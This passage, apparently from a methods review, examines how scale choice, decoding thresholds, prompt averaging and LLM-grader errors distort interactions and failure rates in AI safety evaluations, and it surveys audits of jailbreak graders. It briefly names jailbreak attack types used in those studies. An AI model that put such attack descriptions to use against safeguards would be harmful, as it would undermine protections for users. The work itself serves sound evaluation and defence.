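More than thirty years after Loftus's article, Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed how well psychologists knew its main point, that a change of scale can eliminate some interactions. They gave 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors in psychology, descriptions of three experiments, each with a graph and a researcher's conclusion about an underlying process such as long-term memory. Only four recognised in their written explanations that the removable interaction could be eliminated this way. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks that the team examined mentioned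 that such interactions exist.

They also collected all 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified four of them as crossovers. The rest were removable or borderline. They had to judge nearly half of the 66 from graphs, including two of the four crossovers, because the articles gave too little statistical detail for a firm classification. The survey covers one field and one journal volume. It shows that the other 62 conclusions depended on a scale that few of the researchers are likely to have chosen deliberately, but not that those conclusions were wrong.

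### False interactions in simulations

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) measured how often an analysis shows an interaction that isn't there in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*. They simulated a yes-or-no outcome whose log-odds depended on two unrelated factors that did not interact. For each combination of settings, they generated 10,000 data sets, with sample sizes of 250 to 1,000. They analysed the data with a linear model, which adds the effects to the probability itself, and with logistic regression, which adds them to the log-odds. At the usual significance threshold, a sound test should show a false interaction in 5% of data sets.

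Logistic regression kept to the 5% false-positive rate in the settings compared. The linear model's rate was acceptable when the outcome occurred half the time. When the outcome occurred about 88% of the time, the linear model produced too many false interactions at every sample size, and more of them in larger samples. With two factors that each added 1 to the log-odds per unit, its false-positive rate was too high at every sample size once the outcome was more common than 75%. In large samples, the rate became too high closer to 50%. Weaker factors inflated the rate less in small samples.

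More data makes this worse because the curve produces the same apparent interaction at every sample size, while the margin of error shrinks. In the first worked case, with 100 independent replies from each of the four models, a standard test on the refusal rates would show a significant interaction about 98% of the time, although there is none in log-odds. According to *Interacting With Curves*, an article on the wider problem of testing interactions with models that assume straight lines, the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.

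Domingue and colleagues also derive the false interaction algebraically. Near a log-odds score *s* of 0, the logistic curve is approximately

**rate ≈ 1/2 + s/4 − s³/48**

If *s* is b₀ + b₁x + b₂z, where x and z are the two factors, cubing it produces a term in xz. In a linear model, this term appears as an interaction of about −b₀b₁b₂/8. Suppose the four models have log-odds of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their average is b₀ = 0.5 and each choice adds 0.5, so the formula gives an interaction of −1.6 points. The exact figure is −1.4. By the same formula, the distortion changes sign if one of the choices lowers refusal instead of raising it.

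Domingue and colleagues generated the data with effects that added up in log-odds, so logistic regression was correct by construction, and the simulations don't prove that log-odds are the right scale. If the effects had added up in percentage points, as in the second worked case, logistic regression would have reported a false interaction. In a two-by-two experiment, a linear model correctly estimates the interaction in percentage points, and the finding is false only if it is read as a claim about the hidden score.

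A graded score can have the same problem if it has a maximum. Suppose four models' true safety scores are 6, 9, 9 and 12, but the scale stops at 10. The recorded scores are then 6, 9, 9 and 10, and the interaction is −2 instead of 0. In the simulations, linear models produced false interactions when even a modest share of scores were stuck at a limit. Tobit regression, which treats a score at the top of the scale as "10 or more", brought the error rate back to 5%. Domingue and colleagues found no comparable remedy for scales with uneven spacing, such as a harmfulness rating from 1 to 10, because the analyst usually doesn't know how uneven the spacing is.

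### Opposite signs from one analysis

Logistic regression has a trap of its own. For two choices that are either on or off, it estimates

**log-odds = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₁₂AB**

where A and B are 1 if the choice is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient b₁₂ is the interaction in log-odds. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction in probabilities can have the opposite sign. (A probit model is similar to a logit model but uses a slightly different S-shaped curve.) Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the formula for two on-off choices, where F stands for the logistic curve:

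**interaction in probability = F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₁₂) − F(b₀ + b₁) − F(b₀ + b₂) + F(b₀)**

The interaction in probability is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00. In the third worked case, b₀ is 1, b₁ and b₂ are both 2, and the interaction coefficient b₁₂ is +3, but the formula gives −17.4 percentage points.

A second formula, for factors that vary continuously, shows where the reversal comes from. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two factors and p is the probability at that point, the interaction is

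**b₁₂ p(1 − p) + (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)(b₂ + b₁₂x₁) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)**

The first term has the same sign as the coefficient. The second comes from the bend in the curve, and when both factors increase refusal, it is negative wherever p is above 50%. If the second term has the opposite sign and is larger, the interaction in probabilities has the opposite sign to the coefficient. The second term remains when b₁₂ is zero, so a significance test on b₁₂ doesn't test the interaction in probabilities. In that case, the term is largest in size at refusal rates of about 21% and 79%. Ai and Norton reviewed 72 articles in economics journals from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in such models, and Norton and colleagues report that none of them interpreted the coefficient correctly.

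In the Data Colada blog post *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, Simonsohn (2017) explains the result with a house purchase. Someone who loves a house will almost certainly buy it, so its value as an investment barely changes the probability, but for someone who is lukewarm, that value could determine whether they buy. Love of the house and its investment value don't influence each other, yet they interact in their effect on the probability of buying. Simonsohn calls this a "mechanical" interaction, and uses "conceptual" for one in which the factors do influence each other. In his numerical example, the conceptual interaction is a coefficient of +0.25, while the combined interaction is +11 percentage points in one part of the curve and −8 in another.

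Ai and Norton propose calculating the interaction in probability for every observation and reporting the average. Greene (2010) replied in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* that tests of such quantities are not necessarily informative. Simonsohn notes that +11 and −8 average to +1.5, which describes neither part of the curve.

An interaction's sign can differ between scales even without a ceiling on refusals, as long as some of the rates are near a floor or ceiling. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company that offers mentoring to discourage employees from quitting. Mentoring cut the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect was larger among remote workers in log-odds (−1.46 against −0.59) and as a proportion of those who would have quit (76% against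 30%), but larger among on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4). The same disagreement would arise if these were rates of harmful replies with and without safety training.

### Hard cutoffs

Some outcomes depend only on whether a continuous quantity exceeds a fixed threshold. Domingue, Trejo and colleagues give the example of obesity, which doctors diagnose from body mass index. Greedy decoding applies a similar threshold to the opening of a reply. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible openings, the model refuses whenever the refusal log-odds are above 0 and complies whenever they are below, so the S-shaped curve relating log-odds to the probability of refusal becomes a step.

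Suppose again that A and B each add 2 to the log-odds, and consider three prompts of different difficulty:

| Starting log-odds | Neither | A or B alone | Both | Interaction, greedy | Interaction, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | complies | complies | refuses | +100 | +24 |
| −1 | complies | refuses | refuses | −100 | −24 |
| 1 | refuses | refuses | refuses | 0 | −18 |

On the first prompt, both choices seem necessary. On the second, either is enough, and on the third, neither appears to do anything. Yet the training has the same effect on the log-odds each time. Across the three prompts, the greedy refusal rates are 33%, 67%, 67% and 100%, which show no interaction. They add up because the prompts are evenly spaced in difficulty. If the evaluator replaced the third prompt with another like the first, the rates would be 0%, 33%, 33% and 100%, and the interaction would be +33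 points. Under greedy decoding, the choice of prompts therefore shapes the curve that connects the hidden score to the pass rate. (The same arithmetic can make a skill that improves steadily with model size seem to appear suddenly when evaluators score it against a pass mark.)

Rules for counting failures can also act as thresholds. Suppose the refusal log-odds of the four models are 4, 6, 6 and 8 on every prompt. For single replies, the refusal rates are those in the last row of the earlier table, with an interaction of −1.3 points. Now suppose the evaluator samples 392 independent replies per prompt, as one of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined did, and passes a prompt only if all 392 are refusals:

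| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply refused | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | −1.3 points |
| All 392 replies refused | 0.1% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 87.7% | +12.0 points |

The same models show slight redundancy under one rule and synergy under the other. The stricter rule moves their scores away from the ceiling but puts the model with neither choice at the floor.

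### Averaging over unequal prompts

A test usually contains prompts that models nearly always refuse and others that they rarely refuse. The order of averaging and converting then affects the interaction as well as the individual scores. In this example there are two prompts, and A and B each add 2 to the log-odds on both:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
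| Log-odds, prompt 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-odds, prompt 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean refusal rate | 50.0% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 86.5% | +10.3 points |
| Log-odds of the mean rate | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.86 | +0.78 |

The mean log-odds are the same as in the first worked case, but the interaction in refusal rates is +10.3 points instead of −28. This is the average of two different interactions. The easy prompt's is −3.5 points because it has no room to improve, and the hard prompt's is +24.1 points because it is on the steepening part of the curve.

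Converting the overall refusal rate to log-odds still leaves a synergy of 0.78, shown in the last row, that neither prompt has. A logistic regression that pooled all the replies and ignored which prompt they came from would estimate the same false interaction. Giving each prompt its own baseline in the regression can avoid this, but it requires the evaluator to keep the results for each prompt, not just the overall pass rate.

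Averaging the log-odds first has a different weakness, because a prompt that models already refuse can dominate the result. Suppose the model with both choices had log-odds of 13 instead of 7 on the second prompt. Its mean log-odds would rise from 4 to 7, and the interaction from 0 to +3, but its mean refusal rate would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points.

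## How grader errors change an interaction, by calculation

A grader can miss failures or flag acceptable replies. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. The examples below count failures rather than refusals, so a positive interaction means redundancy.

### The observed failure rate

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and 200 of a model's 1,000 replies are failures. The grader flags 180 of the failures and, by mistake, 24 of the 800 acceptable replies. The observed failure rate is therefore 20.4%, close to the true 20% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In general,

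observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

which rearranges to

**observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate**

Statisticians call the second bracket Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that labels at random and negative for one that does worse than random. For this grader J is 0.87, so the observed failure rate is 3% when there are no true failures and rises by 0.87 percentage points for each percentage point of true failures.

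### Equal errors in all four models

If the grader has the same error rates on all four models of a two-by-two experiment, the term (1 − specificity) enters the interaction twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

**observed interaction = J × true interaction**

Grader errors therefore shrink an interaction in percentage points, but they can't create or reverse one while J is positive. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) derives the same cancellation for the difference between two models. The shrinkage makes an interaction harder to detect. At a J of 0.87, an evaluator needs about a third more replies than with a perfect grader, and at 0.5, about four times as many.

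Log-odds have no such protection. In this example A and B each lower the log-odds of failure by 1.56, whether or not the other is present:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1.1% | +11.1 points |
| Observed failure rate | 20.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 4.0% | +9.7 points |
| True log-odds | −1.39 | −2.94 | −2.94 | −4.50 | 0 |
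| Observed log-odds | −1.36 | −2.53 | −2.53 | −3.19 | +0.52 |

Grader errors multiply the interaction in points by 0.87, as expected. In log-odds, where there is no true interaction, they create an apparent redundancy of about 0.5. Choice A appears to lower the log-odds by 1.17 on its own but by only 0.66 when B is present.

False alarms cause nearly all of the false interaction. They keep the observed rate from falling below 3%, and in the model with both choices they make up about three quarters of the flagged replies. The false interaction would still be 0.52 with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.97, but only −0.02 with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.90. Martin gives a medical example in *Example of Misclassification Bias*. If a test has perfect specificity but catches only 70% of cases, a risk ratio of 2.0 between two groups stays at 2.0, because both groups lose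 the same proportion of their cases. When failures are rare, odds are almost the same as rates, so the same argument applies to log-odds.

The floor can also reverse the sign of a real interaction. If the model with both choices failed 0.5% of the time instead of 1.1%, the true interaction in log-odds would be −0.79, a synergy, but the observed one would be +0.37. Even if combining the choices eliminated every failure, the grader would still flag 3% of the model's replies, and the observed interaction would be +0.23.

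### Errors that differ between models

Training can change how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. A model trained with both choices might discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it, and a grader might mistake the discussion for help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warn that a grader's error rates may shift with the length or style of replies. In the next example, the sensitivity is 0.90 throughout, but the specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.92 in the model with both choices:

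| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0 points |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | |
| Observed failure rate | 19.6% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 11.3% | +5.8 points |

Adding B to a model that already has A cuts the true failure rate by 8 points, from 12% to 4%. The observed cut is 1.3 points, so a developer might drop B as nearly useless. The false interaction is the extra false-alarm rate (6%) times the share of acceptable replies (96%), or 5.76 points before rounding.

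Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general way to calculate such distortions. Each condition has a signed error, *b*, equal to the observed rate minus the true rate:

b = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

The observed difference between two conditions is off by the difference between their signed errors. For an interaction the same reasoning gives

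**error in the interaction = b11 − b10 − b01 + b00**

The signed errors are +7.28 points with both choices, +0.56 with either alone and −0.40 with neither, so the error in the interaction is again 5.76 points. An error of this size can also reverse the sign of a real interaction in percentage points. If A and B alone each left a failure rate of 14% instead of 12%, the true interaction would be −4 points and the observed one +2.2.

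Changes in sensitivity matter less when failures are rare, because there are few failures to miss. Suppose the combined training left specificity at 0.98 but made the remaining failures subtle enough to cut sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.50. The false interaction would then be only −1.6 points.

Crayton's data show how differences in error can affect a comparison. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that didn't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims about them. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with a reference grader 92.4% of the time, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. Some of that spread may be chance, since each rate was calculated from only 20 to 38 acceptable replies and a test did not reject equal rates (p = 0.11).

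A larger check used the same 300 combinations of model and question under four follow-up prompts. A prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points when the automatic scorer graded the responses, and by 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +7.8) when the reference grader did.

The four prompts roughly form a two-by-two design. The other two told the model that the invented thing existed and asked for a direct answer, and one of them also expressed confidence. In that pair, expressing confidence lowered the rate by 16.3 points according to the scorer and 16.7 according to the reference grader. Crayton doesn't calculate the interaction, but it works out to −25.6 points with the scorer's labels and −19.0 with the reference grader's. With the scorer's labels, expressing confidence appears to raise the rate in the first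 pair and lower it in the second, which would make this a crossover interaction. The reference labels don't establish the increase in the first pair, but they came from another language model and may contain errors of their own.

### Correcting the observed rates

An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the first formula for the true rate:

**corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

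Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Applied to the first grader's observed rate of 7.35%, it gives (0.0735 − 0.03)/0.87, or 5%, which is the true rate.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for language-model graders, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the calibration. Its standard error is approximately

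**√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + f² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J**

where p is the observed failure rate among n graded replies, f is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable replies and failures in the calibration set. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of f, with small adjustments for small samples, and Lee and colleagues cut it off at 0% and 100%. In their simulations, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas an interval based on the raw labels almost never did.

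Grading more replies shrinks only the first term, since the other two depend on human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration labels bring the interval's length below 10 points, for a grader with error rates of 30% and 10%. But the observed rate in that example equals the grader's false-alarm rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the cut-off removes the part of the interval below zero. At an observed rate of 50%, the same grader and the same 200 labels give an interval of about 21 points.

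Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labels. If both error rates are small, the interval is shortest when

**m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]**

For the first grader and an observed rate of 4.0%, this comes to about 13 acceptable replies for each failure. When the failure rate is near zero, the evaluator should therefore use most of the labels to measure false alarms.

### Why the correction breaks down near zero

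The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. Take the model that fails 1.1% of the time, which the grader reports as 4.0%, and suppose the evaluator estimates the specificity from 100 acceptable replies. The expected number of false alarms is three, but chance could easily give one or five:

| False alarms in 100 acceptable replies | Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
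|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.95 | −1.2% |

Four or more false alarms make the corrected rate negative, which happens in about 35% of such samples even if the evaluator has graded an unlimited number of replies. A negative rate has no log-odds, so the evaluator can't calculate an interaction on the log-odds scale, where false alarms distort it most.

Published corrections have run into this limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that correctly classified 91 of 94 negative examples, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower than that. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audited whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, based one specificity estimate on only three labels. Three of the four rates corrected with that estimate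 were negative.

Setting negative estimates to zero makes the average estimate too high, because it raises estimates that chance has pushed below zero without lowering any that chance has pushed too high. In a two-by-two experiment, the model with both choices is usually closest to zero, so the adjustment usually biases the interaction towards redundancy.

The correction can also produce impossible scores above 100%, as it did for 30 of 35 scores in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026). For 28 of those 30, the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The intervals allowed for sampling error in the calibration, so a more likely explanation is that the grader's error rates on the calibration set differed from those on the replies being tested.

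### Why each model needs its own calibration labels

Labelling one calibration set and using it for all four models is cheaper, but it can't remove a false interaction. With shared error rates, the specificity cancels as before, and

**corrected interaction = observed interaction/J**

Because J is below 1 for any imperfect grader, this enlarges every interaction, including one caused by grader errors. In the example with a false interaction of 5.8 points, an evaluator who applied the grader's error rates on the other three models to the model with both choices would estimate its failure rate at 10.5% instead of 4%, and the false interaction would grow to 6.5 points. Using the correct specificity for each model would remove it.

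Fiedler found a severe case on biology questions, where Mistral Large graded two models' reasoning without seeing their final answers. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's replies but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B, which was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
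| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Separate calibration avoided this false certainty, but the result was useless because the grader was so poor and each model had only about 240 labelled replies. Fiedler advises evaluators to compare J between models before sharing a calibration set. That check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were nearly tied.

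A later method, PPI++, avoids dividing by J. It takes the failure rate in a hand-labelled sample of the model's replies and adds a fraction of the grader's failure rate on the full test minus its rate on that sample. As the grader gets worse, the fraction falls towards zero and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, especially with poor graders. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ correctly gave Gemma the lead but put it at 14.9 points, with an interval (5.9 to 23.7) that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

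One advantage of the older Rogan-Gladen correction is that it remains valid when the calibration set and the test have different failure rates, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, so evaluators can include extra failures in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of prediction-powered inference, from which PPI++ derives, is biased in that situation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a method that calibrates continuous grader scores. Its intervals were nine times narrower than those of the Rogan-Gladen correction, but its estimates were off by up to 14 points when the calibration set had a different success rate from the test.

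### How many labels an interaction needs

Even with a good grader, the corrected interaction has a wide margin of error. Suppose an evaluator has unlimited graded replies from the four models with failure rates of 20%, 5%, 5% and 1.1%, and calibrates the first grader separately on each model with 100 acceptable replies and 100 failures. The corrected interaction then has a margin of about ±7.3 points, against a true value of 11.1. The estimate of the 1.1% rate alone has a margin of ±3.8 points, and reducing that to ±0.5 would take about 5,800 hand-labelled acceptable replies from that model. Collecting 100 of its failures would require searching about 9,000 replies.

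Crayton used 48 labelled replies per prompt to correct the measured difference between two prompts. The difference was 11.3 points with the automatic scorer, 7.0 with the reference grader, and 3.2 after correction (interval −14.6 to +19.7). Crayton recommends having raters label the same cases under both conditions instead, where that is affordable.

When the failure rate is near zero, hand labels alone can be more precise than a corrected grader. If people labelled 200 random replies from the model that fails 1.1% of the time, the margin would be about ±1.4 points, compared with ±3.8 points if the 200 labels were used to calibrate the grader. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. At 95% accuracy, the corrected grader is more precise than the same number of hand labels only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and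 94%. At 99% accuracy, the lower limit is about 1%.

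## How often graders are wrong, by human check

In published comparisons, graders agreed with human labels from about 50% to 99% of the time. Agreement of 50% is no better than guessing between two equally common labels. Much of the variation in agreement comes from which replies people labelled.

### Replies that another grader had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one of the largest checks, has 6,642 labelled replies. The research team put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some requests were plain, and the others used four types of attack. Two types appended machine-optimised text, one of them guided by a grader's scores. The third tried random changes up to 10,000 times, and the fourth had a second model rewrite the request. A grader called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled only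 those it flagged as harmful.

The labellers scored each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. That included partial compliance with many caveats and harmful instructions that wouldn't have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves. Workers on a commercial labelling platform, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the platform's assignments, they found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

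The labellers rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so its flag was wrong nearly four times in five. The team then tested four other graders (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier) on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. On average, these graders did slightly better than guessing.

Accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Accuracy also varied considerably between categories of harm and individual requests. A different cutoff would not have helped much. On Llama's replies, JailJudge's probability of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attack types, where 0.5 is chance.

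These results apply only to the replies left after screening removed the easy refusals, so they don't show that graders mislabel half of all replies. Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. A second grader that is right about the other 900 and about 55 of the flagged ones is 95.5% accurate overall. But the observed failure rate depends heavily on those 100 difficult replies, so it can be badly wrong even when overall accuracy is high. We also can't tell from this study how many failures StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed.

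The team corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack that relied on thousands of random attempts went from the highest success rate to the lowest. A single false alarm is enough for such an attack to count as a success, and a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will almost certainly produce at least one false alarm across 10,000 harmless replies.

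### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why a correction can change the order. They treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack meets the true criterion for success, for a given population of requests and set of conditions. Comparing two success rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the grader measures both equally well.

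Even when a grader is equally accurate on two models, its errors can bias the comparison between them. In one of the paper's examples, both models fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second.

One team of jailbreak researchers noticed that both of its graders often marked a safe type of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models. Under the team's rule-based grader, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under its ChatGPT grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

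The prompts can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, written to test compliance with OpenAI's usage policy. They concluded that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline.

### Which way the errors run

Four studies give enough detail to estimate both sensitivity and specificity. *SARSteer* (2025) covers five audio models with and without a defence against harmful requests. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) relies on labels from two safety experts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares models without safety training to models trained with two versions of DPO. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) audits jailbreak replies from 150 small models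 and counts any coherent reply other than a refusal as a failure.

| Study | Replies checked | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 98% | 86% |
| Chang and colleagues | 383 | 98% | 63% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 87% | 87% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 88% | 99% |

The graders erred in different directions. Those in the first two rows mostly raised false alarms, while the one in the last row mostly missed failures. That last grader's sensitivity would probably be lower in ordinary use, because half of the sample consisted of replies it had flagged.

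Published error rates can also have the wrong denominator for a correction. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which is 10 false alarms out of all 270 replies. The correction formula uses the rate among acceptable replies only, which is about 13%.

Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals and harmful content. It was about 80% accurate and gave a failure rate of 54.9%, compared with 29.7% from the human labels. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard's labels matched human labels 96.3% of the time on a different sample. That sample contained replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests for excessive refusal without using jailbreaks, and the comparison excluded replies on which the three human labellers disagreed.

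Matching refusal phrases such as "I cannot" did worse than WildGuard on the same XSTest replies, agreeing with people 90.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for phrase matching and 0.93 for WildGuard. Phrase matching can fail more badly on harmful content. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), phrase matching labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A Claude grader had a kappa of 0.86 with a human labeller on 185 of that study's replies.

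### Partial compliance and the rubric

Graders are more reliable at labelling refusal than unsafe compliance. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) checked two graders against human labels on 185 replies to harmful requests. The graders matched the human labels for refusal on 182 and 183 replies, and for unsafe compliance on 178 and 177. Kappa was 0.92 and 0.95 for refusal, and 0.78 and 0.76 for unsafe compliance. All but one of each grader's errors on unsafe compliance were false alarms.

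People also have trouble labelling replies that fall between refusal and compliance. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators labelled 500 samples with a kappa of 0.84, but their agreement was 97% for refusals and only 49% for partial refusals. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two people labelled 240 replies, chosen to include many on which automatic graders disagreed. After resolving their disagreements, they still labelled 108 replies ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132, and Llama Guard on 102.

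How a study handles disputed replies can change its failure rate. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, pairs of labellers had an average kappa of only 0.31 and disagreed on 143 of 525 replies. The harm rate was 17.5% among the replies they agreed on, and 23.6% once a fifth person had ruled on the rest.

Agreement between human labellers can also depend on the model that wrote the replies. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and found 0.82 for GPT-4o's replies but 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The labellers most often disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer.

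Clear instructions may prevent much of this. Two annotators using the detailed coding scheme from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified a sample of 100 replies as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, and they agreed on every reply.

Automatic graders can still apply a detailed rubric very differently. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 replies from a Qwen model and the same four categories: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Five of them show the range:

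| Grader | Compliance | All non-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The smaller graders usually labelled compliant replies as evasion, especially when the harmful content was inside a story or a historical account. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of 900 replies from a Gemma model as compliant, yet its labels matched Gemini's 78% of the time because most replies were refusals. A small human check suggests that even Gemini missed some compliant replies. After weighting, people labelled 27.1% and 28.2% of samples from the two sets as compliant, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for Gemini on the same replies.

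Bin Safi also tracked how decisions made after labelling changed one grader's results. Some replies explained how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Counting these replies as evasion instead of refusal raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Together with two other adjustments, it raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while compliance barely changed. An evaluator who changed the rubric partway through a two-by-two experiment could easily mistake a shift of this size for an effect of training.

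### Whether errors differ between trained models

None of these studies measured grader error rates for all four models in a two-by-two training design, and no other published audit appears to have done so.

The audit by Chang and colleagues comes closest to a designed grid of training runs. Their 150 models combined 25 sets of pretraining data with three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds, but all had the same kind of safety training. The share of flagged replies that people confirmed ranged from 1% to 89% across the data sets, but with only about 16 labelled replies per data set, chance could produce such a spread (p = 0.32). The researchers stress that this result doesn't show that the grader makes the same errors on every data set.

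Detecting a difference in specificity between models would take many more labels. If specificity were 63% for one model and 73% for another, an evaluator would need about 340 hand-labelled acceptable replies from each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Yet a 10-point change in just one of the four models would create a false interaction of about 7 points if 70% of that model's replies were acceptable.

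Some evidence suggests that training a model to resist attacks changes the errors graders make on its replies. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested a Llama 3 model trained this way. Its grading pipeline used simple rules first, then WildGuard for replies the rules couldn't settle. All 13 jailbreaks that people confirmed had gone to WildGuard. The paper attributes this to the defended model's subtler, borderline replies.

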